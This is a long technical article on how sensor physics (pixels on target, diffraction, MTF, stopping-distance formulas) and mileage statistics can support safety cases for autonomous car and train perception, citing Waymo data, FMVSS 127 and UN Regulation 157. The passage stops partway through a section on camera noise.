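# Arguing from physical sensing limits in safety cases for autonomous perception

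## What a sensing-limit argument claims and why test miles fall short

A sensing-limit argument uses the physics of a sensor to bound what a perception system can detect. Before writing any detection software, engineers can calculate how much detail a camera records at a given distance, how much light returns to a lidar (a sensor that times laser pulses) or how strong an echo reaches a radar. If these bounds can support part of a vehicle's safety case, the case need not rest only on the number of miles driven.

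A car that must stop for a pedestrian 1.75 m tall might carry a thermal camera, which records the infrared radiation that warm bodies give off. If the camera has a 14 mm lens at f/1.2 (the focal length is 1.2 times the width of the opening) and 480 rows of pixels, each 17 µm across, the image of the pedestrian at 100 m is about 14 pixels tall. An engineer can calculate this without driving the car, and no software update changes it. The calculation does not show whether the software will find a person in those 14 pixels, and most of the difficulty in using physics for safety comes from this gap between image size and detection.

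### The terms of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes its safety case as a formal way to explain how a developer decides that a car is safe enough for public roads without a human driver. A safety case uses reasoning to connect claims to evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out false, such as "the car detects a standing adult at 80 m on a dry night in at least 99.9% of encounters". Evidence is anything that bears on a claim, such as test results, calculations or crash records.

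UL 4600 is a voluntary industry standard for autonomous products. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021), it lets manufacturers choose how to test perception but requires them to support their claims with at least two numbers: how often the system misses real objects and how often it reports objects that are not there. Both are necessary because a detector that reported a pedestrian in every frame would never miss one, but it would also keep the car from moving.

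Every claim of this kind holds only within an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and light for which the developer designed the system, so the claim about dry nights does not cover fog.

A sensing limit is a bound on detection set by the sensor, the scene and the medium between them, independent of any software. A ceiling is a claim that a system can detect no more than a given amount, and a floor is a claim that it detects at least a given amount with a stated probability.

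### What failure-free miles can establish

The most natural evidence for safe driving is safe driving. How much of it would be enough is a question in elementary statistics.

Suppose a car has the same small probability F of a fatal failure in every mile, independently of every other mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. Now suppose that a fleet has in fact driven n miles without a death. The record counts against any value of F that would have made such a clean run unlikely, and the usual convention is to rule out values that give it a probability below 5%. The boundary is where

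(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small F, ln(1 − F) is approximately −F, so F ≈ 3/n. After n failure-free miles, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n per mile. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. They used the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. Dividing 3 by that rate gives roughly 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a fatality before a developer could claim to match human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

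That figure is a minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. If one death occurs, the same binomial reasoning replaces the 3 with about 4.7, and the requirement rises to some 435 million miles. It also answers only the easiest question one could ask. Kalra and Paddock worked out two harder ones, for deaths and for the more frequent outcomes:

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
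|---|---|---|---|
| that the rate is no higher than the human one, given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| what the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that the rate is 20% better than the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Testing takes billions of miles because deaths are rare. The precision of an estimated death rate depends on how many deaths have occurred, and estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96. At the rate for human drivers, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Testing a safer car would take even more miles because it would have fewer deaths per mile.

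### What 300 million miles settle

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its total had passed 300 million by late October (Fraga, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, 2026) and grows by about 50 million miles a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). Tesla announced 10 million robotaxi miles in December 2026, but it was unclear whether that total included supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Even if all 10 million miles were driverless and none involved a death, the 3/n rule would exclude only rates above 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human figure.

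Waymo has driven enough miles to compare its injury crash rate with that of human drivers. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The reduction is 95% for crashes with serious injury or worse and 93% for crashes that injure pedestrians. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, found in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough for a police report was 68% below the human rate. Differences this large are hard to attribute to flaws in the comparison, but they concern only one company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that crash-rate studies are limited to operators that publish their mileage.

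The evidence on deaths is weaker than the raw total suggests. Three hundred million miles is more than 275 million, but those miles are not free of fatalities. In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to police accounts in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Nothing in the report suggests that the Waymo was at fault, but the human benchmark also ignores fault, so a fair count has to include him. The benchmark is also a poor match because it averages over all American roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, while Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in a handful of cities. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, which leaves fewer people aboard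 who could be killed. Waymo says that it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. At the present pace it would reach 11 billion miles in a little over fifty years, though a growing fleet would get there sooner.

More driving would eventually make up the shortage of miles. A separate weakness is the assumption that all miles are alike. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the RAND inference assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. Both change constantly in a commercial fleet.

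Software is the first part of the system to change. Waymo's figures pool the miles of many releases, which is a sensible way to measure the company's overall effect on road safety but provides only weak evidence that the latest release is safe. A software fix can also fail. Waymo had finished deploying one by 17 November 2025, after its cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. A year later the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents dated from after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so counting crashes would not have revealed the problem.

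Test miles also give little evidence about conditions that a fleet seldom meets. In June 2026 a recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymo cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The fleet had driven more than 200 million miles by then. In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company from the state's freeways over work-zone incursions, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Snow is a clearer case, because the cities in Waymo's published comparison get hardly any, and driving more miles in Phoenix will not make up for that.

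The places where the cars drive change as well. By October 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, with 15 more to follow and plans for London and Tokyo (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The benchmark injury-crash rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a record from one city must be adjusted before it is applied to another. A new city also starts with few miles. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis in June, and by the end of that month the cars had driven 8.6 million miles there without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, but a fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have had none about 15% of the time, by luck. The difference in Atlanta is already clear for crashes with injuries of any severity, with about 7 against an expected 56.

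Crash counts also make it hard to judge perception in particular, because they reflect the performance of the whole car and the behavior of everyone around it. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviews 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag and finds that a striking number involved serious mistakes by other drivers. A car may also detect a pedestrian late and avoid a crash only because the pedestrian steps back, yet that mile still counts as safe.

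### An information bound, an empirical criterion and a demonstrated range

If test miles alone cannot show that a car is safe, a claim about how far its sensors can detect objects seems a useful addition to the safety case. A claim such as "the camera can detect a pedestrian at 100 m" may mean at least three things, which support different conclusions.

The claimed limit may be an information bound, which is a ceiling that no algorithm can exceed, given a model of the sensor and the distribution of scenes. Every pixel in a thermal camera carries some noise. If a pedestrian's coat is nearly as warm as the wall behind, some recordings with the pedestrian will look just like recordings of the bare wall, and no software can reliably tell them apart. An information bound quantifies the effect of this overlap. For example, the bound might be that no detector with a 1% false alarm rate can find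 more than 70% of such pedestrians at 100 m. This is a mathematical result, only as reliable as its assumptions about noise, optics and scenes.

It may instead be an empirical criterion, meaning a threshold, such as a number of pixels, at which particular observers or detectors reached a stated success rate. Suppose that trained observers picked out a person half the time when the figure was 10 pixels tall. Our pedestrian has 14 pixels at 100 m and would meet that criterion. But the threshold was measured only for those observers and images. A neural network might succeed with 6 pixels, or fail with 20 because the person is crouching. An empirical criterion therefore doesn't set an upper or lower bound on any other system's performance, although engineers can reasonably use one to choose a lens.

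A sensing limit may also be a demonstrated range, the distance at which tests have shown that this system detects a given object reliably enough. Only this kind of limit accounts for the software that will run in the car. The same statistics apply to it as to test miles. If testers present a pedestrian at 100 m in 300 independent trials and the system misses none, the miss rate under those conditions is at most 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. Three hundred trials take far less testing than 275 million miles, but a 1% bound is a modest result, and it may not hold after the next software release. Computer simulation helps less here than elsewhere. Hoss and colleagues reviewed the field and concluded that sensor hardware interacts with its surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate, so real-world tests remain essential.

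People who mistake an empirical criterion for an information bound will declare a task impossible when a better network could perform it. If they mistake the criterion for a demonstrated range instead, they will approve a car based on how other observers performed on different images.

### Why a ceiling cannot stand in for a floor

Safe driving needs a floor. The car has to detect the pedestrian at some minimum distance with high probability, or it will not stop in time. Physics supplies a ceiling. Write R_stop for the distance at which the car must detect the pedestrian, R_det for the distance at which it reliably does, and R_max for the ceiling. Safety requires

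R_det ≥ R_stop,

and physics guarantees only

R_det ≤ R_max.

If R_max is smaller than R_stop, the safety claim is false. Suppose the car needs 80 m to stop, but its maximum sensing range on a warm evening is 60 m. If the sensor model behind the 60 m figure is right, no amount of training data or uneventful driving can make the claim true. The developer can fit a longer lens or add a second kind of sensor. Otherwise, the developer has to narrow the ODD by excluding warm evenings or lowering the permitted speed until the car can stop within 60 m.

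If R_max is larger than R_stop, much less follows. With a ceiling of 200 m, the software might detect pedestrians at 190 m or only at 20 m. In the Atlanta and Austin school bus cases, it is hard to believe that the sensors failed to record a stopped bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, which is among the largest and most conspicuous objects on a street. Something later in the system failed to act on the recording, so even an exact calculation of sensor performance would not have found the fault.

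A generous ceiling still helps direct testing. Repeating the calculation for every combination of distance, temperature and weather in the ODD identifies the combinations where R_max only just exceeds R_stop. The software has almost no spare information in those conditions, so a few hundred trials there are more useful than another million miles at noon.

Unlike mileage evidence, a ceiling also remains valid after a new software release or a move to another city. The calculation doesn't depend on the software, and it still applies in the new city as long as the air, temperatures and pedestrians there stay within its assumptions. However, mileage can reveal failures that nobody thought to model, which is the main reason to want both kinds of evidence in a safety case.

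The ceiling plays a different role when the danger is that a system detects too much. A hospital might install a coarse thermal sensor to notice when patients fall, and promise that the sensor cannot reveal who they are. The ceiling is then the safety claim itself, and no floor is needed. Inability arguments, which hold that an AI system cannot cause some harm because it lacks the capability, have the same form. Such arguments also depend more heavily on getting the physics right. A carmaker who sets the ceiling too low will restrict the car more than necessary, which costs money, but if the hospital sets it too low, the sensor may be able to identify patients. An empirical criterion gives little protection against that error because it reflects only what earlier observers or software could do. The hospital needs an information bound and a sensor model that remains accurate for the installed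 device.

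## Working out the detection range that safety requires

The distance at which a car must detect a pedestrian, R_stop, has two parts. From the moment the pedestrian becomes detectable until the brakes take hold, the car keeps its speed v for a delay t and travels v·t. It then slows at a constant rate a. Braking lasts v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it takes another v²/(2a). Together,

R_stop = v·t + v²/(2a).

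At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), a vehicle travels 14 m during a delay of 0.5 s. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 m/s², takes another 55 m, for a total of 69 m. With gentler braking at 4 m/s², the total is 110 m. At 130 km/h, the two totals rise to 111 m and 181 m.

| Speed | Range needed at 7 m/s² | Range needed at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 13 m |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 31 m |
| 60 km/h | 28 m | 43 m |
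| 100 km/h | 69 m | 110 m |
| 130 km/h | 111 m | 181 m |

Engineers often need the reverse calculation, because they know the range R of a sensor and want the highest safe speed. Solving the same equation for v gives

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2aR).

If our thermal camera can detect a pedestrian only within 60 m on a warm evening, the car can drive at up to 92 km/h if it brakes hard, or up to 72 km/h if it brakes at 4 m/s². At those speeds it would stop just short of the pedestrian. A real design adds a buffer of a few meters, partly because the camera may sit well behind the front bumper.

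### Which factors matter most

The table below starts from 69 m (100 km/h, a 0.5 s delay and braking at 7 m/s²) and changes one factor at a time.

| Change | Range needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Road slopes downhill at 5% | 73 m | +4 m |
| Pedestrian walks toward the car at 5 km/h | 75 m | +6 m |
| Delay of 1 s | 83 m | +14 m |
| Braking at 4 m/s² | 110 m | +41 m |
| Speed of 130 km/h | 111 m | +42 m |
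| Packed snow, braking at 2 m/s² | 207 m | +138 m |

Speed and grip affect the required detection range far more than the other factors. Tires can slow a car by at most about μ·g, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.8 m/s², so the braking distance from a given speed is inversely proportional to μ. A 5% downhill slope adds little to that distance on dry asphalt, but on snow it takes away a quarter of the available braking and adds 63 m. A safety case that gives a required range without stating the road surface is therefore incomplete.

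A pedestrian crossing the road hardly changes the stopping distance but can reduce the time available, because the person may not be in the car's path, or even in view, until the car is closer than R_stop.

### Perception delay and the frames needed to confirm a detection

The delay t runs from light reaching the sensor to the brakes taking effect, and includes exposure, computation, the decision to brake and the build-up of brake pressure. It accounts for a larger share of the total distance at lower speeds, rising from a fifth of the 69 m at 100 km/h to almost half of the 9 m at 30 km/h.

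Delay can also limit the speed of a robot that dodges obstacles instead of braking. *How Fast Is Too Fast?* (Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza, 2019) analyzes a flying robot that moves sideways around obstacles without slowing down. In a simplified version of its argument, a sideways shift of d meters at acceleration a takes √(2d/a) seconds, so a robot with sensing range R and delay t can fly no faster than R/(t + √(2d/a)). A drone that sees 5 m ahead, must shift by 0.5 m and can accelerate at 20 m/s² can safely fly at 18 m/s with a delay of 0.05 s, but at less than 10 m/s with a delay of 0.3 s. The same extra 0.25 s lowers the safe speed of a car with 69 m of range only from 100 to 95 km/h.

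Much of a car's perception delay may come from confirming a detection over several images before acting on it. A camera that takes 30 images per second produces 108,000 an hour. If the detector wrongly reported a pedestrian in 1% of them, a car that braked on any single report would brake unnecessarily about a thousand times an hour. Requiring three reports in a row would cut this to about once in nine hours if errors in successive images were independent. The real improvement is smaller because these errors usually are not independent. For example, a poster of a person looks like a person in every image.

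The car covers more distance before it can react if the system waits for three detections in a row to confirm a pedestrian. At 100 km/h the car moves 0.9 m per frame. A detector that finds the pedestrian in 90% of frames needs nine frames for a 99% chance of three detections in a row, which takes 0.3 s and 8 m. If it finds the pedestrian in only half of the frames, it needs 57 frames, and the car travels 53 m. A range measured by the first correct detection can therefore greatly overstate the range at which the system confirms the pedestrian. The test should record where the system confirmed the pedestrian, or the calculation should include the confirmation time in t.

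Czarnecki's lecture slides, *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, give a sample requirement that the system detect pedestrians within 10 m, with a delay of at most 0.5 s and a miss probability of 10⁻⁹ or less. Ten meters is enough to stop from 32 km/h with hard braking. The miss probability is much harder to establish than the distance. By the 3/n rule, showing it with 95% confidence would take 3 billion independent trials without a miss.

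### The US emergency braking rule and the 50 m figure

The US federal standard FMVSS 127 (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*) requires ordinary new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. It does not specify a detection range. To pass, a car must avoid touching a mannequin on a test track, at up to 60 km/h when an adult mannequin crosses the road, 55 km/h when it stands still and 65 km/h when it walks ahead of the car in the same direction. In the last test the car closes on the mannequin at only 60 km/h, so with a 0.5 s delay, no test requires more than 28 m of range with hard braking, or 43 m with braking at 4 m/s².

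Testers repeat some of these runs in the dark, at 0.2 lux or less (roughly moonlight), with low beams and then with high beams. The other conditions are easy. The track is dry and nearly level, with a peak friction coefficient of 1.02, and the tests exclude rain and fog. The air temperature can range from 0 to 40 °C, and the upper end would be difficult for a thermal camera because a person then barely stands out from the background. The standard also limits unnecessary braking. At 80 km/h, a car must not brake hard for a steel plate on the road or for the gap between two parked cars.

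Most manufacturers must currently comply from September 2029. On November 24, 2026, the regulator proposed moving the date to September 2031, but it has not yet issued a final rule. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, preliminary tests of 2025 models indicated that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reported that the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users.

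The highest speed in the US rule's pedestrian tests is 65 km/h. Its tests at up to 100 km/h involve a stopped or slower vehicle ahead, in daylight, with the driver also pressing the brake. *LYNRED Mobility Dataset* (Arbez, Matias et al., 2026), which describes road images recorded partly with the camera of our running example, states that US regulations require a car at 100 km/h to detect pedestrians at 50 m or more. The regulation contains no such requirement, but the paper uses that distance to work out how small a pedestrian a detector has to find.

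The 50 m figure is also too short for its stated speed of 100 km/h. Arbez and colleagues say that it assumes an almost instantaneous reaction. Stopping within 50 m would then require braking at 7.7 m/s², which is plausible on dry asphalt. With a delay of 0.5 s, only 36 m remain for braking, and the car would have to slow at 10.7 m/s², more than the roughly 10 m/s² that the friction of the official test track allows. With the same delay and braking at 7 m/s², a range of 50 m is enough for 83 km/h. A detector that works reliably at 50 m would therefore have more range than the US pedestrian tests require, but not enough to make a car safe at 100 km/h.

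### Slowing down to match the sensors

An automated driving system chooses its own speed, whereas an emergency braking system has to cope with whatever speed the driver chooses. Johansson, Alissa and colleagues (2017), in *A Strategy for Assessing Safe Use of Sensors in Autonomous Road Vehicles*, build a safety argument on this difference. They argue that it is very hard to show that sensors are good enough for every scenario that might occur, but that an automated car can compensate for weak sensing by driving more slowly or keeping more distance. Their strategy requires the sensors to determine their own current capability, which the car then takes into account when deciding how to drive.

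The developer then has to show that the system never overestimates its detection range, rather than that the camera always detects a pedestrian at 110 m. If fog cuts the range to 40 m and the system estimates this correctly, the inverse formula gives a speed of 57 km/h with braking at 4 m/s². If the system's estimate stays at 110 m, it will drive at 100 km/h and need almost three times the available distance to stop. An overestimate is dangerous because a sensor gets no signal from a pedestrian it has missed. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, include reliable self-reports from sensors among the goals of a safety argument and mark that goal as an open research question.

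*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) already ties a car's maximum speed to its detection range. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The manufacturer must declare the system's maximum speed, up to 130 km/h, based on its forward detection range. While driving, the system must lower its own speed limit to suit the weather and the state of its sensors. The regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognize a target and generate a control signal, allowing for wear over the vehicle's lifetime. This is a range the system has been shown to achieve, not the physical limit of its sensors. The system must also run self-checks, such as confirming that it has detected an object at or beyond the declared distance since the car started.

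The system must be able to stop for a stationary road user at any speed up to its operating maximum. The regulation classes a collision risk as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid it. A car with a 0.5 s delay needs to see 149 m ahead to stop from 130 km/h without braking harder than that. The requirement for crossing pedestrians is less demanding. The system must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian at speeds up to 60 km/h, and above that it need only adopt strategies that make a collision less likely. Pedestrians are not supposed to be on these roads, but a driver whose car has broken down may be on foot there. The UN has since adopted a further supplement to this text, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

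The regulation also uses the stopping formula in another form. When another vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to impact exceeds v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where v is the difference in speed. Multiplying by v gives the stopping formula v²/(2a) + v·t, with braking a = 6 m/s² and delay t = 0.35 s.

### Hidden pedestrians and traffic behind

A familiar rule of driving is to go slowly enough to stop within the distance the driver can see is clear. Czarnecki lists this rule among the basic requirements for automated driving and points out that the visible distance depends on the road as well as the sensor. A crest or a bend can reduce the visible road to 40 m for a camera with a 200 m range, and the car can slow down to compensate.

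People who enter the road from the side are harder to allow for. In one of the US tests, a child-sized mannequin walks out from behind two parked cars at 5 km/h. In the tightest permitted layout, it comes into view about 2.2 m from the middle of the car's path and reaches the middle about 1.6 s later. A car at 50 km/h covers 22 m in that time and needs 21 m to stop with hard braking, so it can just avoid the mannequin. At 60 km/h it covers 26 m and needs 28 m. The eCFR text limits this test to 50 km/h. Doubling the camera's range would make no difference, and if the child ran, the car would have to be going even slower.

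Slowing down can also endanger the people behind. Suppose the car brakes from 100 km/h at 7 m/s² and the next driver brakes just as hard, but 1.5 s later. That driver needs a gap of 42 m to avoid a collision, and many people follow at half that distance. If the car brakes at only 4 m/s² and the driver behind still brakes at 7 m/s², a gap of about 11 m is enough. Detecting the pedestrian at 110 m instead of 69 m allows this gentler braking, so it protects the traffic behind as well. A car that responds to poor sensing by driving very slowly on a motorway creates a different danger, because drivers approaching at full speed may not expect it.

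No speed above walking pace is safe against every person who might step out from behind a parked car, so designers must decide which events the car has to allow for. Responsibility-sensitive safety, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, does this with fixed assumptions about reasonable behavior. It requires a car to keep a distance of at least

v·ρ + ½·a₊·ρ² + (v + a₊·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

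from the vehicle ahead. Here ρ is the response time, a₊ the most the car might accelerate during it, b the braking it commits to, v_f the speed of the vehicle ahead and b_f the hardest that vehicle might brake. For a stationary obstacle and no acceleration, this reduces to the stopping formula. An acceleration of 2 m/s² during the response time would raise our 69 m to 73 m.

Such rules give a clear answer at every moment, but only for behavior within their assumptions. Gyllenhammar and colleagues object that worst-case assumptions can make a car needlessly slow, while assuming that others follow the rules can make it unsafe. They favor precautionary safety, in which developers estimate the probability of each type of accident or near-accident and compare it with an acceptable frequency. The estimates include rare but severe events, such as an animal running into the road. Suppose people are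 equally likely to step out at any distance ahead of the car. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the stopping distance from 21 m to 9 m, so the car would hit fewer than half as many of them, and at lower speeds. Whether 50 km/h is acceptable then depends on how often people step out on a given street.

Precautionary safety deals better with the hidden child, because the developer doesn't have to classify the event as reasonable or unreasonable. But it requires estimates of how often rare events happen, and those frequencies are hard to measure for the same reason that deaths per mile are. Gyllenhammar and colleagues also say that the method needs to be extended to all relevant types of accident. For now, a developer can use fixed rules to set a minimum distance and estimated frequencies to decide where the car should drive more slowly than those rules require.

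### Trains

Steel wheels grip steel rails poorly, so a train braking in an emergency slows at roughly 1 m/s². From 160 km/h, with a delay of 0.5 s, it needs about 1 km to stop. That is much farther than an on-board sensor can reliably detect a person, even where the track is straight. A train that could detect people only within 200 m would have to stay below about 70 km/h, which is too slow for all but a few main lines. Railways instead use signals to keep trains apart and fences to help keep people off the track.

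Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, cite a finding that train drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. They conclude that the industry should reconsider how it uses human drivers as a benchmark for automated trains. They also report that the safe.trAIn research project on driverless trains considers a 1% probability of failure on demand an appropriate target for perception. Czarnecki's sample requirement for cars is ten million times stricter. The looser target is easier to defend on a railway, where perception supplements other protection and often could not prevent the collision.

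## Calculating what a camera can record at a given range

A car travelling at 100 km/h has to detect a pedestrian from 69 m away to stop in time by braking hard. The amount of information a thermal camera can record about the pedestrian at that distance depends on its lens and sensor, the temperatures in the scene and the air between the camera and the pedestrian. Engineers can calculate each effect separately to find which one most limits the information the software receives.

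### Pixels on target

A lens with focal length f forms an image f·H/D tall of an object of height H at distance D. Dividing by the pixel width p gives the number of pixels that the object spans:

pixels on target = (f/p) × H/D.

The ratio f/p is the focal length in pixels. For the thermal camera, it is 14 mm / 17 µm, or about 824. Arbez and colleagues use an equivalent formula to find that an adult spans 28.8 pixels at 50 m and a child 1 m tall spans 16.5. The other distances below are stopping distances from 100 and 130 km/h.

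| Distance | Adult's height (1.75 m) | Adult's width (0.5 m) | Child's height (1 m) | Width covered by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 28.8 pixels | 8.2 pixels | 16.5 pixels | 6 cm |
| 69 m | 20.9 | 6.0 | 11.9 | 8 cm |
| 110 m | 13.1 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 13 cm |
| 181 m | 8.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 22 cm |

A lens with twice the focal length would double every count but narrow the horizontal field of view from 42° to 22°. Ten meters ahead, the camera would cover 1.9 m on either side of its axis instead of 3.9 m and could miss someone about to step off the curb. Jobert, Delubac and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend a narrow thermal view for distant pedestrians and a wide color view for near ones in *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking*. Most of them work for the thermal sensor maker Lynred, and the others work for the glassmaker Saint-Gobain.

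Smaller pixels raise the count too. With 12 µm pixels and the same focal length, the adult at 50 m would span 40.8 pixels. The extra pixels add detail only if the lens forms a sharp enough image.

### Diffraction

Light spreads as it passes through the opening of a lens, so even a perfect lens turns a point into a small disk with faint rings around it. The radius of the disk, out to the first dark ring, is

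r = 1.22·λ·N,

where λ is the wavelength and N is the f-number. For thermal radiation with a wavelength of 10 µm and a lens at f/1.2, r is 14.6 µm. The whole disk is 29 µm across and covers 1.7 pixels. The color camera that Jobert and colleagues paired with their thermal one has an f/2.2 lens and 3.45 µm pixels. For green light its disk has a radius of only 1.5 µm, so diffraction hardly affects it. Real lenses fall short of this ideal because of aberrations, manufacturing flaws and poor alignment, as *Enhancing Image Resolution* (2024), a simulation study of a satellite camera, points out.

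By a convention called the Rayleigh criterion, two points count as resolved when the centers of their disks are at least r apart. For the thermal camera, this corresponds to a separation of 7 cm at a range of 69 m. The contrast between the points fades gradually as they move closer, with no abrupt change at that separation.

*Small detectors in infrared system design* (Holst and Driggers, 2012) compares the two effects using the ratio λN/p. Below 0.41 the pixels limit the detail, and above 2 the lens does. The ratio for our camera is 0.71, so both limit it. At f/1.2, 6 µm pixels would raise the ratio to 2, and smaller pixels would add almost no detail.

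### Sampling and false patterns

A camera needs at least two pixels to record one cycle of a pattern (one light bar and one dark bar). Engineers call this the Nyquist limit. At 69 m, the finest pattern the thermal camera can record correctly has a 17 cm cycle.

A pattern with u cycles per pixel, where u is between 0.5 and 1, produces the same pixel values as a coarser pattern with 1 − u cycles per pixel. This effect is called aliasing. For example, if a railing 69 m away has a bar every 10 cm, which is 0.84 cycles per pixel, it appears in the image as a pattern with 0.16 cycles per pixel. The bars then seem to be 52 cm apart, about the width of a person. Blur from the lens and pixels reduces the false pattern's contrast to about 5% of the railing's original contrast. If the bars are 10 K warmer than the gaps, that still leaves a difference of about half a kelvin, several times the camera's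 noise. Software cannot correct the error from a single image because a real railing with bars 52 cm apart could have produced the same pixel values.

### Blur and the modulation transfer function

The modulation transfer function (MTF) is the fraction of contrast that an optical system preserves at each level of detail. An MTF of 1 means that the bars of a pattern keep their full contrast, and an MTF of 0 means that they merge into uniform gray. For a detail of u cycles per millimeter on the sensor, a perfect round lens has

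MTF_lens = (2/π)·[arccos(s) − s·√(1 − s²)], with s = u·λ·N,

and square pixels that fill the sensor have

MTF_pixel = |sin(π·p·u) / (π·p·u)|.

The lens passes nothing finer than 1/(λN), or 83 cycles per millimeter for our camera. The Nyquist limit is 29.

Motion adds more blur. Each pixel of an uncooled thermal sensor is a tiny plate that takes time to warm up and cool down. Lynred's *PICO640-046/046+TM* (2026), a datasheet for a sensor with the same number and size of pixels as our example, gives a time constant τ of less than 12 ms. If the image moves across the sensor at speed w, the resulting factor is

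MTF_motion = 1/√(1 + (2π·u·w·τ)²).

A pedestrian walking across the road at 69 m moves only 0.2 pixels in 12 ms. When the car turns at 10° per second, as it might on a city street, the whole image moves 1.7 pixels in the same time.

To get the MTF of the system, engineers multiply those of its parts. The table does this for upright details at 69 m.

| Detail at 69 m | Lens | Pixel | Total, car going straight | Total, car turning at 10°/s |
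|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body, 50 cm wide | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Legs 12 cm wide, 12 cm apart | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Finest recordable bars, 8.4 cm wide | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

On a straight road, blur barely reduces the contrast of the pedestrian's figure as a whole but removes almost half the contrast between the legs. In the turn, the legs nearly merge. Tests are needed to determine whether a neural network misses more pedestrians as a result, because the MTF alone is not enough to predict this.

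Multiplying the MTFs of the parts works only when they affect the light independently, and a windscreen in front of a camera breaks this condition. Suppliers have begun to state their requirements as an MTF at half the Nyquist limit, according to *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (2023). Wolf, Ulrich and Braun (2023), in *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms*, show that nobody can check such a requirement by measuring the glass alone. A windscreen is a very weak lens and shifts the camera's focus slightly. No camera lens is in perfect focus over the whole image, so the shift can worsen an existing focus error or correct it. When Wolf and colleagues placed a windscreen in front of a driver-assistance camera, the camera's MTF fell from 52% to 39% in one direction but rose from about 46% to 53% in the other. A safety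 case therefore needs a measurement of the camera behind its own windscreen, and replacing the windscreen creates a different optical system from the one measured.

Thermal cameras can't work behind an ordinary windscreen because the glass blocks thermal radiation completely. Jobert and colleagues had a hole drilled in a windscreen and filled it with a window of infrared-transparent material. The camera behind this window kept 84% of its signal.

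### Noise, exposure and glare

A color camera counts photons, and photons arrive at random. A pixel that records S electrons on average (one for each photon it registers) varies by about √S from image to image. The electronics add read noise of r electrons. If the pedestrian's pixels differ from the background by ΔS electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio in each pixel is

ΔS / √(S + r²).

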